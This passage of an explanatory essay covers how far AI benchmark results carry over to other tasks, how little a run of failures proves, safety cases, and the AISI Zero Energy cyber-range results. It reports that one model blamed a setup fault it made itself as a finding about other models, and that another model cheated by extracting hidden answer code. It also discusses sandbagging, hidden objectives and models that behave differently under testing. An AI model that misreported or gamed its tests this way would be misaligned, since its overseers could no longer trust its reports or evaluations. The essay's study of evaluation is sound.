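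A theory of this kind should also predict which abilities are unrelated, but the general factor makes this difficult. In Freiesleben's example, reasoning and emotional intelligence should be independent, yet in Zhu's data every pair of benchmarks is positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. If a new test of emotional intelligence had a correlation of 0.7 with reasoning scores, Freiesleben would generally suspect the benchmark before the theory. But two flawless tests could also produce that figure if newer and larger models were better at both. A network for language models therefore has to include the correlations expected among models of similar size and age, which the human theory did not need.

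## Whether results carry over to other tasks and to real work

When benchmark scores are correlated, a model near the top of one benchmark is probably near the top of others. People who use test scores often need a more specific prediction. A researcher with a new language model design wants to know whether a test that takes minutes can predict how well a full-size version will handle ordinary text. A company that has trained its model to fix more software bugs wants to know whether the model has become better at programming in general. A manager may want to know whether the model at the top of an index can do the office's work.

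### Associative recall and ordinary text

In the key-value memory task described earlier, which researchers call associative recall, a model that has read "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1" must answer 3 when C appears again. Predicting ordinary text often requires the same ability. If an article has already mentioned Tim Rice, the word after the next "Tim" is probably "Rice", and a model that did not learn about Rice in training can predict it only from the earlier mention.

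By 2023, researchers were using associative recall to judge designs meant to replace attention, the part of a transformer that compares each token with every earlier one. Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts, because doubling the length quadruples the number of comparisons. Gated convolutions, an alternative that needs less computation, combine tokens in patterns that don't depend on the text. They had solved the task perfectly, which gave researchers some reason to expect them to match transformers on real text.

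They did not. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, trained 17 models of five designs on the same collection of text and compared their perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A model that always gave that token one chance in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and lower perplexity is better. The best gated convolutions were up to 2.1 perplexity points worse than transformers.

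To find out where the gap came from, Arora and colleagues divided the test tokens into two groups. One group contained tokens that completed a pair already seen in the same text, like the second "Rice". The researchers left out pairs that had appeared more than 1,250 times in training, such as "of the", because a model can predict those from memory. The remaining repeated pairs made up only 6.4% of all tokens. The share of the gap due to them is

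share = (gap on repeated pairs × 0.064) / overall gap

where each gap is a difference between the logarithms of two perplexities. The table gives the perplexities for a transformer and for Hyena, one of the gated convolutions.

| Model | All tokens | Repeated pairs | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 125 million parameters | 11.01 | 2.16 | 12.45 |
| Hyena, 158 million parameters | 11.60 | 5.00 | 12.28 |

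On the repeated pairs, the logarithms differ by 0.84, and multiplying by 0.064 gives 0.054. This is slightly more than the overall difference of 0.052, so recall accounts for all of the difference, and Hyena is slightly ahead on the other tokens.

The average share across the gated convolutions was 82%. This figure is approximate, because the paper lists 98% for a larger Hyena model whose perplexities imply only about two-thirds. The weakness in recall was still large, since a transformer with 70 million parameters did better on repeated pairs than a Hyena model 20 times its size.

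One narrow ability therefore explained most of a difference in general performance, but the usual test of that ability had not shown that difference. The old test had one question per list, always in the same position, and fewer than 50 different symbols. Real text can require several recalls in one passage, over varying distances, with a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. Arora and colleagues proposed a harder version, multi-query associative recall. After reading "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1", the model might have to give the values for D, A and C, which are 1, 2 and 3. Gated convolutions had to be larger to pass this test on longer lists, while transformers did not.

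The most convincing evidence that recall caused the gap came from altering a model. The researchers modified fewer than 10% of the layers in a simple gated convolution, adding a form of attention that acted only on repeated pairs. The altered model predicted ordinary text better than the transformer did. Repeated pairs don't include looser kinds of recall, such as connecting a phrase with a synonym used earlier, so recall may account for more of the gap than these pairs suggest.

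### MAD and larger models

*Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (Poli, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach from one task to six, under the name mechanistic architecture design (MAD).

| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Recall | Return the values for several keys, as in the multi-query test |
| Fuzzy recall | Do the same when keys and values are several tokens long |
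| Noisy recall | Do the same with irrelevant tokens scattered among the pairs |
| Selective copying | Repeat certain tokens in order and leave out the noise |
| Compression | Pack a sequence into a single token's activation, then reconstruct it |
| Memorization | Learn fixed associations during training, without seeing them in the prompt |

Training a small model on these tasks takes minutes. Poli and colleagues compared the results with those of more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They estimated the lowest perplexity each design could reach with a given amount of computing. Designs that scored higher on the small tasks tended to reach lower perplexity, and the relationship was strongest among designs of the same family. They also used the tasks to develop designs that mix several types of layer. These reduced perplexity by up to 20% compared with the best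 existing designs, using the same amount of computing.

Makers of narrow tests seldom check their predictions against so many full models. But the agreement was in rank order, so a developer could use MAD to discard weak designs early, though it would be a poor way to estimate how far apart two good ones will be at full size. Because the researchers trained a new small model on each task, the result also applies to designs rather than finished models, and an evaluator can't use it to infer what a particular chatbot will do.

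### How training settings changed the recall results

In *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) suspected that some of the low recall scores came from poor training. They examined the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes a model's parameters. They ran more than 3,000 experiments, using about 20,000 GPU hours.

Transformers did well over a wide range of learning rates. Hyena and Mamba scored close to zero at most rates and close to perfect only in a very narrow band. The few rates tried in *Zoology* could easily miss that band. With a finer search, Mamba solved lists much longer than its hidden size, the number of values it uses to represent each token. Earlier researchers had concluded that designs of this kind needed a hidden size about equal to the length of the list. Careful tuning also helped Hyena, but at small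 sizes it still scored below the transformer.

The number of layers also affected the ranking. The transformer always solved the task with two layers but failed with one, while a well-tuned one-layer Mamba succeeded. A researcher could have put either design first by choosing how many layers to give them. Adding a simple convolution allowed the one-layer transformer to succeed too.

These experiments make the multi-query test weaker evidence of what a design can learn. They don't overturn the finding that recall explained most of the gap on ordinary text, although some of the models in that comparison may also have had unsuitable settings. A design that trains well only within a very narrow range of learning rates also has a practical disadvantage, since a developer may be able to afford only one full-size training run.

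Okpekpe and Orvieto also mention that designs like Mamba can match a transformer's perplexity and still do worse on tasks that involve copying from the prompt or learning from it. A narrow test that predicts perplexity, as MAD does, may therefore not predict performance on those tasks.

### Retrieval heads

If an artificial task exercises the right ability, training on it might improve a finished model's performance on real tasks. Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2025), in *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, tested this for long documents, where artificial training data is attractive because people must read a lot of text to write each real example.

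The researchers took two models that could handle about 8,000 tokens, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and trained them to handle 32,000. The three target tasks were answering a question from one relevant paragraph among many, answering a question that requires three connected facts, and picking out the two documents in a set of ten that support a statement.

For each task, they compared real training data with five artificial kinds. The most artificial kind, symbolic data, replaced sentences with lists or dictionaries of random four-character codes. The other four differed in how naturally they expressed the relevant facts and in whether the surrounding text was varied or repeated a few sentences about grass and sky. The table gives the Llama model's F1 scores on the real tasks.

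| Training data | One paragraph | Three facts | Two documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Symbolic | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Most realistic artificial text | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Best artificial text for the task | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Real data | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.81 |

Training on artificial data worked almost as well as training on real data for the two-document task, but it barely helped on the one-paragraph task. More realistic data was not reliably better. On the one-paragraph task, the most realistic artificial text made the model perform worse than it did with no further training, and the most effective artificial text used codes in place of real names.

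A better guide was how training affected the model's retrieval heads. Attention in a transformer is split into many units called heads, and retrieval heads are the ones that copy relevant text from the input. Zhao and colleagues scored every head on how much it did this, in models trained on real data and in models trained on artificial data. They compared the scores using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the scores have the same pattern across heads and 0 when they have nothing in common. Models trained on artificial data did better on the real task when their pattern was closer to the one learned from real data. Artificial data that worked badly also tended to produce fewer retrieval heads.

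A shared mechanism could predict whether gains on an artificial exercise transfer to a real task, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose a model finds the right passage 60% of the time and then draws the right conclusion from it 50% of the time, so it answers 30% of questions correctly. If an exercise strengthens the attention heads that the real task uses, and the model then finds the passage 90% of the time, it will answer 45% correctly. If the exercise instead strengthens heads that respond only to lists of codes, the model may get a perfect score on the exercise and still answer only 30% of the real questions correctly. Even the useful exercise can't raise accuracy above 50%, because it doesn't improve how often the model draws the right conclusion.

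Zhao and colleagues likewise concluded that learning the right heads seems necessary for good performance but is not enough. Some artificial data trained mostly the same heads as real data, but less effectively. Patching the heads that a weak model shared with a strong one improved the weak model's results. This is better evidence than the correlation alone because it shows that the heads affect the answers.

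The measure is of limited use for forecasting, because calculating it requires a model trained on real data for comparison, and a developer who has that data can test on the real task directly. It is probably more useful for helping to explain why an artificial dataset failed and suggesting what a better one should exercise.

### Training for SWE-bench

Developers of coding models often start from a more realistic benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 tasks from 12 Python projects. In each task, a model receives a project's code and a description of a problem, and has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. Many developers train models on records of agents solving tasks like these, then present the higher scores as a gain in coding ability.

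Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested that interpretation in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, a position paper for the ICML machine-learning conference. They chose Django, a web framework that supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If training for SWE-bench improves general coding skill, it should also help with other work on Django's code.

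They built three tests from 359 of Django's methods, which are short, named blocks of code:

- **Generation.** The model writes a method from its description, with the rest of the file in view.
- **Completion.** The model sees the first half of a method and writes the second.
- **Repair.** The model receives a file with one corrupted method and the resulting error report, and has to find and correct the method.

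The researchers used Django's own test suite to check whether each answer was right. As a more distant comparison, they added 341 recent programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench. They then tested seven publicly available models that other developers had trained for SWE-bench. The table shows how many points each gained or lost compared with the model it was built from.

| Model | SWE-bench | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
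|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

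Every model improved greatly on SWE-bench. On the other four tests, scores fell in 18 cases and rose in 10, and no model improved on all four. Many of the smaller changes could be due to chance, since a score of 65% on 359 items has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Shibaev and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as no change in general ability, with occasional harm. Two models, SWE-agent-LM-7B and OpenHands LM 32B, sometimes failed to follow the instructions, but most of the others kept to the required format and still did not improve.

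Generation is an exception to the overall count of 18 to 10. Six of the seven models improved on it, all except SWE-agent-LM-7B. The gains are small and the models share only three starting points, so this is weak evidence that some skill at writing new methods carried over.

The researchers themselves also trained two models on one Django task at a time. Each model improved by 5 to 23 points on the task it was trained on. On the tests it was not trained for, scores rose in 5 of 18 comparisons and fell in the other 13. Three of the five gains were again on generation.

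The tests may have put the seven public models at a disadvantage. Their developers had trained them to work as agents, which open files, run code and revise their work over many steps, but the Django tests allowed only one reply and no tools. Shibaev and colleagues chose this format to separate the model's own ability from the software around it. Their results are good evidence that SWE-bench training does little for single-reply coding, but weaker evidence about other work that agents do, such as managing files from a command line.

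SWE-bench scores alone could easily mislead a buyer about how well a model does on other coding tasks. SWE-agent-LM-32B scored 40.2% on SWE-bench, while Qwen3-32B, a general model without the same training, scored 23.0%. But on LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-32B scored 61.0% and SWE-agent-LM-32B scored 25.2%.

These results are compatible with the strong correlations between benchmarks across large collections of models. Models in those collections differ in size, training text and general training, which all affect many abilities at once, so a high score on one benchmark is a sign of those broader advantages. Training for that benchmark can raise the score without them, and the score is then no longer a good sign of them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less informative once people optimize for it.

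Shibaev and colleagues still consider benchmarks useful for telling apart models that differ widely in ability. They recommend a single benchmark only for quick checks during development, and suites of varied tasks for research on training methods. For a narrow use, such as a company's private code, they favour trials with the people who will use the model. They suggest testing the most advanced models on open-ended projects, for example in hackathons where organizers assign AI assistants to teams at random. They also want funding to maintain suites, a shared list of the skills that make up coding ability, and reports from researchers on which gains transferred to other tasks.

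### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

GDPval, a benchmark that imitates paid work, was expensive to build and drew on hundreds of experts. Shortly after its release, GPT-5.2 matched those experts, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, while the economic effects of AI remained modest. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect models that improve on GDPval and two similar benchmarks to also become more useful in practice. But they point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that a model could take over a whole job.

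Epoch AI then tested models on work its own staff do. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather background information and use tools, and graders held their work to the standards they would apply to an employee.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met an average of 65% of the requirements on the graders' lists. Even so, Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. The requirements they missed may also be the harder ones. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

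In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. The work met many of the other requirements, but a reader who didn't check the setup would have drawn a false conclusion from it. In general, models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgement.

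The choice of tasks makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If evaluators remove tasks that models can do, the models' failure on all the remaining tasks is less surprising.

In November, Hong (2026) reported on newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Again, none of the six met the standard for employees, not even the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. One of those two, Claude Fable 5.2, had just set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). An employer could not have inferred from that record that the model was ready to do this work unsupervised.

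In October, the index and the graded work agreed about the two leaders, since Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were close on the index and tied on the work. But one comparison can't show how often the two measures agree. An average over 11 tasks also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. If one model's lead typically varied by 25 points from task to task, its average lead would have a margin of error of about 15 points, enough to hide a real difference between models that tied. These tasks also come from one research organization, so a law firm or a hospital might get a different ranking.

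More specific indices can recover some of the information that the general index leaves out. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but in software engineering GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. The software engineering scores would help someone choose a model for programming. They would help less with choosing one to plan research or design a clear chart, because those tasks are hard in ways that require judgement, which few benchmarks can grade automatically.

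### Conditions for a result to carry over

Results from narrow tests have carried over when the tests reproduced the demands that made the larger task hard. Single-query and multi-query recall tests are meant to measure the same ability, but only the multi-query test requires several lookups over varying distances, and it alone exposed the weakness that appeared in ordinary text. The developers also had to give each design suitable training settings to make the comparison meaningful. The strongest evidence that results carry over comes from cases where researchers improved the narrow ability and the wider result improved too, as happened when they added attention for repeated pairs.

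Results from broad benchmark suites have carried over best to other benchmarks, and between models whose training was also broad. In Zhu's data, a simple average of scores on other benchmarks predicted scores on work-like tests fairly well. ADeLe's ratings predicted answers on new benchmarks, though less accurately than on familiar ones. Both predictions were for tasks with clear instructions and an agreed way of scoring, and Epoch AI's staff found that the models did worst on work that had neither.

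These relationships were all measured on particular models and may not hold after further training. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 7.0% of SWE-bench tasks and 47.4% of the Django repairs. After training for SWE-bench, the resulting model, OpenHands LM 32B, solved 37.2% of SWE-bench tasks but only 13.9% of the Django repairs. Anyone using the SWE-bench scores to predict performance on the Django repairs would have wrongly expected an improvement.

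## Whether a test can show that a capability is absent

Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release may hope that it fails tests of a dangerous skill, such as breaking into computer networks. But failures are harder to interpret than successes. If a model repairs a faulty program once, and the repair is genuine, then it can repair that program under the conditions of the test. If it doesn't, it may lack the skill, or the evaluator may have given it a poor prompt or too little time. Failure is good evidence that a skill is absent only if the evaluator brought out the model's best work and the tasks covered the different ways it might have succeeded.

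OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a clear case of weak elicitation. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games, when run with the benchmark's official software. Its score tripled after OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories to make room for more. In one game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had solved more than the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with the new settings. The leaderboard results therefore didn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol was incapable of solving the later levels.

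Successes need checking too. When METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software tasks the same model could complete, the result depended heavily on how METR treated attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer, which takes some skill, but not the skill the task was meant to measure. Evaluators can often tell whether a success used the intended skill by reading the record of what the model did. The record of a failure is less helpful, because evaluators can't tell from it what the model would have done with a better prompt.

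### How much a run of failures rules out

Even with ideal elicitation, a run of failures may just be bad luck. Suppose a model has the same probability, p, of succeeding each time it tries a task, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that would make such a run of failures only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

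The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is nearly −3. After 30 failures, the bound is about 10%. The table gives the exact bound for several numbers of attempts, and the chance of seeing at least one success from a capability that works 2% of the time.

| Attempts | Upper bound on p if all fail | Chance of seeing a 2% capability at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 45% |
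| 50 | 5.8% | 64% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99.8% |

If many evaluators each made 50 attempts at a task that a model completes 2% of the time, more than a third of them would never see it succeed. Whether such a rare success matters depends on the use. A translator with that success rate would be of little use, but the same rate could be enough for someone who can make 500 attempts and tell which ones worked, since about ten should succeed.

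Attempts are often less independent than the formula assumes. Suppose a model fails all 30 attempts on a test, ten at each of three tasks. The bound of about 10% applies to the model's average success rate on those three tasks. The sample is closer to three than to 30 when estimating the share of similar tasks that the model could solve at all, and the bound on that share is 63%.

Neither column of the table covers untested tasks or better elicitation, because p is the success rate on particular tasks with a particular prompt, set of tools and budget. p may change if any of these do. A thousand failures at the later levels of that puzzle game under the old settings would have put the bound at 0.3%. That bound would have been correct for those settings, but useless for predicting what the model did after OpenAI changed them.

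### Inability arguments

Developers have to decide whether to release a model even though they can't test everything, and many have relied on its failures when doing so. One way to make the reasoning explicit is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The method has been part of the British nuclear industry since 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). When Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketched one for an advanced AI system, they used an inability argument, which holds that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. They add that they don't claim their sketch would be sufficient. In outline, an inability argument goes like this:

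1. The harmful outcome requires a certain capability.
2. Any model with that capability could also do certain easier tasks, called proxy tasks.
3. This model fails the proxy tasks, even when evaluators do their best to help it succeed.
4. The model therefore lacks the capability, and the risk that it will bring about the outcome is low.

Failure on proxy tasks is strong evidence that an outcome is out of reach only if every route to that outcome requires the skill the tasks measure. For example, a person who can't swim one length of a pool can't swim the English Channel, but could still take a ferry to France.

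Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out such an argument for cyberattacks in detail. They start with "risk models", each of which combines a type of attacker, harm and target. They argue that developers should test at least the easiest ones, because a model that can't help with a basic attack probably can't help with an advanced one. Their main example concerns whether a model could raise a technical person without security training to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". The proxy tasks are easy to score because the solver has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system.

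A model counts as unable here if it scores below the threshold for a dangerous amount of help, even if it solves some of the exercises. To set the threshold, evaluators need to know how people at each skill level do on the same exercises.

Goemans and colleagues list possible faults in their own argument and call them defeaters. The table gives some of these defeaters and other limits they mention.

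| What the developer has to show | What could be wrong |
|---|---|
| The risk models include the easiest routes to harm | Governments may keep some methods of attack secret |
| The proxy tasks are good stand-ins for the real thing | Evaluators may have an incentive to pick tasks that the model does badly |
| The threshold matches real levels of skill | Volunteers in an experiment may try less hard than real attackers |
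| Better elicitation would not change the result | An attacker may have better training data than the evaluators, or the model may underperform deliberately |
| Monitoring after release will catch new kinds of attack | Harm may spread before anyone can respond |

The second step seems the weakest. Goemans and colleagues define a proxy task as one on which performance correlates with the capability of concern. That condition is easy to meet, because models' scores on most benchmarks correlate with one another. The argument depends on a much stronger condition, that a model which fails the proxy tasks would also fail at the real task. The template includes this requirement, but the support it proposes is expert judgement, experiments with people, and tests of how well someone can forecast results in new conditions. It leaves the further claim that evaluators have considered every relevant feature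 of the proxies as "an assumption unsupported by evidence".

Tasks that are easy for people also aren't always easy for models, so it is hard to choose proxies that are reliably easier than the outcome. Claude Fable 5, for example, failed nearly all of the visual questions that people found easy. A model could likewise fail a beginner's security exercise because of the exercise's format and still complete a task that experts consider harder.

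Elicitation is a serious problem too, but evaluators can make progress on it. Goemans and colleagues recommend trying better prompts, adding tools and training the model further on the task until more effort brings little improvement. But more effort on the chosen tasks will not reveal a route that nobody listed. The researchers call uncertainty about completeness "perhaps the core challenge" for safety cases of this kind.

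They also suggest attaching a probability to each claim, which would make the conclusion look less certain than it does in a diagram of supported claims. If an argument has five steps, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole argument has a 59% chance.

### The Zero Energy test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into without human help. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI range called The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended company network with a planted way in. AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier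 GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The times and costs in the table come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run early. The formula used for consecutive failures can also give a lower bound on the success rate when every run succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which puts the 95% lower bound on its success rate at 78%, so luck is unlikely to explain the result.

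What the result means outside the test depends on the conditions, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes most fully. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally limit a model's help with hacking. The network had automated defences but no security staff watching it and responding. A set-up error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they had no login details or internet connection. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users.

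Three of these conditions made the test easier: the missing safeguards, the missing staff and the extra access. The successes therefore show only that the Astra models can compromise this network from a favourable starting point when nobody is trying to stop them. The test didn't measure whether they could get in from outside, avoid detection or succeed with safeguards on. AISI plans to separate breaking in from moving around inside the network in the next version.

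For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same three conditions have the opposite effect. They made the test easier, so the model's failure is stronger evidence of inability. Even so, AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The upper bound on its success rate also depends on how many attempts it had. If it had 12, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, the bound would be 22% under those exact conditions.

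GPT-5.6 Sol did have some general hacking skill. The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the model found several previously unknown flaws in real software. On the same suite of real systems, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%), according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. That is a large gain, but much less abrupt than the change on Zero Energy, from no successes to success in every completed run.

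Long tests tend to produce abrupt changes like this because a model has to get many steps right in a row. Suppose a task has 20 steps and one mistake ends the attempt. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish about 1% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 82%. Real models can retry and recover, so the actual relationship is less simple. But when a model fails every attempt at a long task, it is still hard to tell how close it came or how soon its successor will succeed. Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer".

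AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning the models can do at least this much and probably more. It also reports that both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. This matters for inability arguments because a model that searches for its own way in may find one that the risk models don't include. AISI planted no route in its test, so the test could reveal such an ability. But if a model had failed, AISI still could not have concluded that it would find no route through a different network.

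OpenAI used a more cautious rule while it was still assessing Astra. Its highest cyber rating, "Critical", covers models that can, for example, devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Early results were so strong that OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that level, so it decided to take precautions. It later gave both Astra models the rating, and AISI considers the Zero Energy results to support it. Acting before a capability is proven makes sense when successes are much easier to interpret than failures. But the rule needs a trigger, such as strong early results. No set of tests can rule out a capability entirely, so without a trigger every model would count as Critical.

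### Whether regulators should ask for evidence from inside the model

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that tests that look only at a model's outputs cannot verify some claims of absence. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB-53. They argue that many of these call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives or has only limited ability to cause a catastrophe, although independent testers generally have no access to the model's internals. Their reading of the rules is partly subjective, and they checked only four of the 21 instruments against the primary legal text.

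A model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. If a model perfectly conceals an objective during testing, its answers will be identical to those of a model without that objective.

The strength of this argument depends on how often a model with a hidden objective would pass the test. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that models without one always pass. If a model with a hidden objective also always passes, a pass leaves the chance at 10%, however long the test is. If it passes only half the time, a pass lowers the chance to about 5%. The argument is therefore decisive only if a model with a hidden objective would always pass. Otherwise, outputs can make a hidden objective less likely without ruling it out.

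For capabilities, Seth and Sankarapu's position is less clear. They accept that behavioural tests can establish that a capability is present and can often support "narrow capability bounds", but not that such tests can establish "bounded catastrophic capability". Both bounds are claims about what a model can't do. They differ in degree, since the second covers many more routes and a mistake about it would do far more harm. Evaluators can also partly address the problem without interpreting the model's internals, by training the model on the task and seeing whether the ability appears. Goemans and colleagues expect this to expose most deliberate underperformance, although it can fail if the training examples are poor.

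Seth and Sankarapu want legal texts to state what behavioural tests can and can't establish. They also want evaluators who already get early access to models to try adding three kinds of internal evidence, in a voluntary pilot. Take the claim that a model reliably refuses a certain type of dangerous request. The developer would have to provide:

- a linear probe, which is a simple formula that predicts from the model's activations whether a request is of that type;
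- activation patching results that identify the parts of the model responsible for refusing;
- a comparison showing that this mechanism appeared during safety training and wasn't there before.

An independent body would set minimum standards in advance. For instance, the probe would have to score at least 0.95 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Evaluators would then repeat the analysis on secure hardware with a fixed computing budget, and publish the outcome whether or not it supported the claim.

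The most common reply is that these methods are too immature. Several recent studies found that sparse autoencoders, the concept-finding networks mentioned earlier, did worse than simple probes on practical tasks. Seth and Sankarapu agree that the field isn't ready for a legal requirement, and say this is why the pilot should be voluntary. They think evaluators could use probes and some patching now on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that full patching isn't yet feasible in secure hardware for models above about 400 billion, which include many of the models that regulators worry about most.

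Two results have been cited as evidence that narrow methods can work. In one, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. In the other, teams with tools for studying a model's internals did better at finding its hidden objective than a team without access to the data. The second result is hard to interpret because the teams differed in more than their tools.

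Other critics worry about false confidence. A probe can give the same result on every run and still detect something that has no effect on the model's behaviour, and an official certificate would make that mistake look like proof. Seth and Sankarapu call this the strongest objection to their proposal. They answer that three independent kinds of evidence are less likely to all be wrong than a single kind is. Using three kinds helps if they have different weaknesses, but it helps less if they all rely on the same examples of dangerous requests or if the developer has trained the model to pass.

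Absence is also difficult to show with internal evidence. If a probe trained on known kinds of deception finds nothing, the model may be honest, or it may be deceptive in a way the training examples didn't include. The probe's result therefore needs the same assurances about sensitivity and coverage as a failed hacking attempt. The pilot's example avoids the problem by testing for something that should be present, a mechanism for refusing. Seth and Sankarapu exclude claims that evaluators can't check on a set of examples, which would seem to exclude a general claim that a model has no hidden objectives.

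A third group of critics argues that better behavioural tests and safety cases can provide good enough bounds, as they do for aircraft and medical devices. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers know far more about how aircraft fail than about how models fail, and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft will meet. This reply is fair for a general-purpose model on open release, but weaker for a model that does one job with few permissions, because a developer can list most of the ways things could go wrong.

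Seth and Sankarapu say they would change their minds if, for example, pilots showed that the three kinds of internal evidence were no better than good behavioural tests at telling well-behaved models from cleverly misbehaving ones. Researchers could start that comparison with small models in which they have planted a hidden objective, so that they know the right answer. If the pilots fail, Seth and Sankarapu think governments should stop asking developers for claims that nobody can verify.

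## How to choose a test for a given decision

Michael Kane's theory of educational testing, known as argument-based validity, is a good basis for choosing a test of a language model. Kane applies validity to a particular interpretation or use of a test's scores rather than to the test itself, and whoever proposes that use must argue for it.

Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt Kane's method to machine learning. In their version, researchers define the conclusion they want to draw, list the conditions under which the scores would support it, collect evidence for and against each condition, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

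One of Freiesleben and Zezulka's cases is the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, in which 160 teams used a long-running survey of American families to predict six outcomes for teenagers, such as school grades. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone, the best score on any outcome was 0.23. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that predictions from the kind of data usually available are very likely to be poor. They don't conclude that nobody can predict how lives turn out, because that would require enough data and a survey that recorded everything relevant. This one had about 4,200 families and nearly 13,000 variables, and later interviews with 40 of the children and their families revealed influences it had missed, such as support from people outside the immediate family. The narrower conclusion is enough for an official deciding whether to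 fund such predictions.

### From the decision to the test

For someone choosing a test of a language model, the same reasoning gives a procedure with five steps:

1. Name the decision and the options.
2. Write down the claim that the decision depends on.
3. List the rival explanations of a good score and of a bad one.
4. Choose the cheapest test on which those explanations predict different results.
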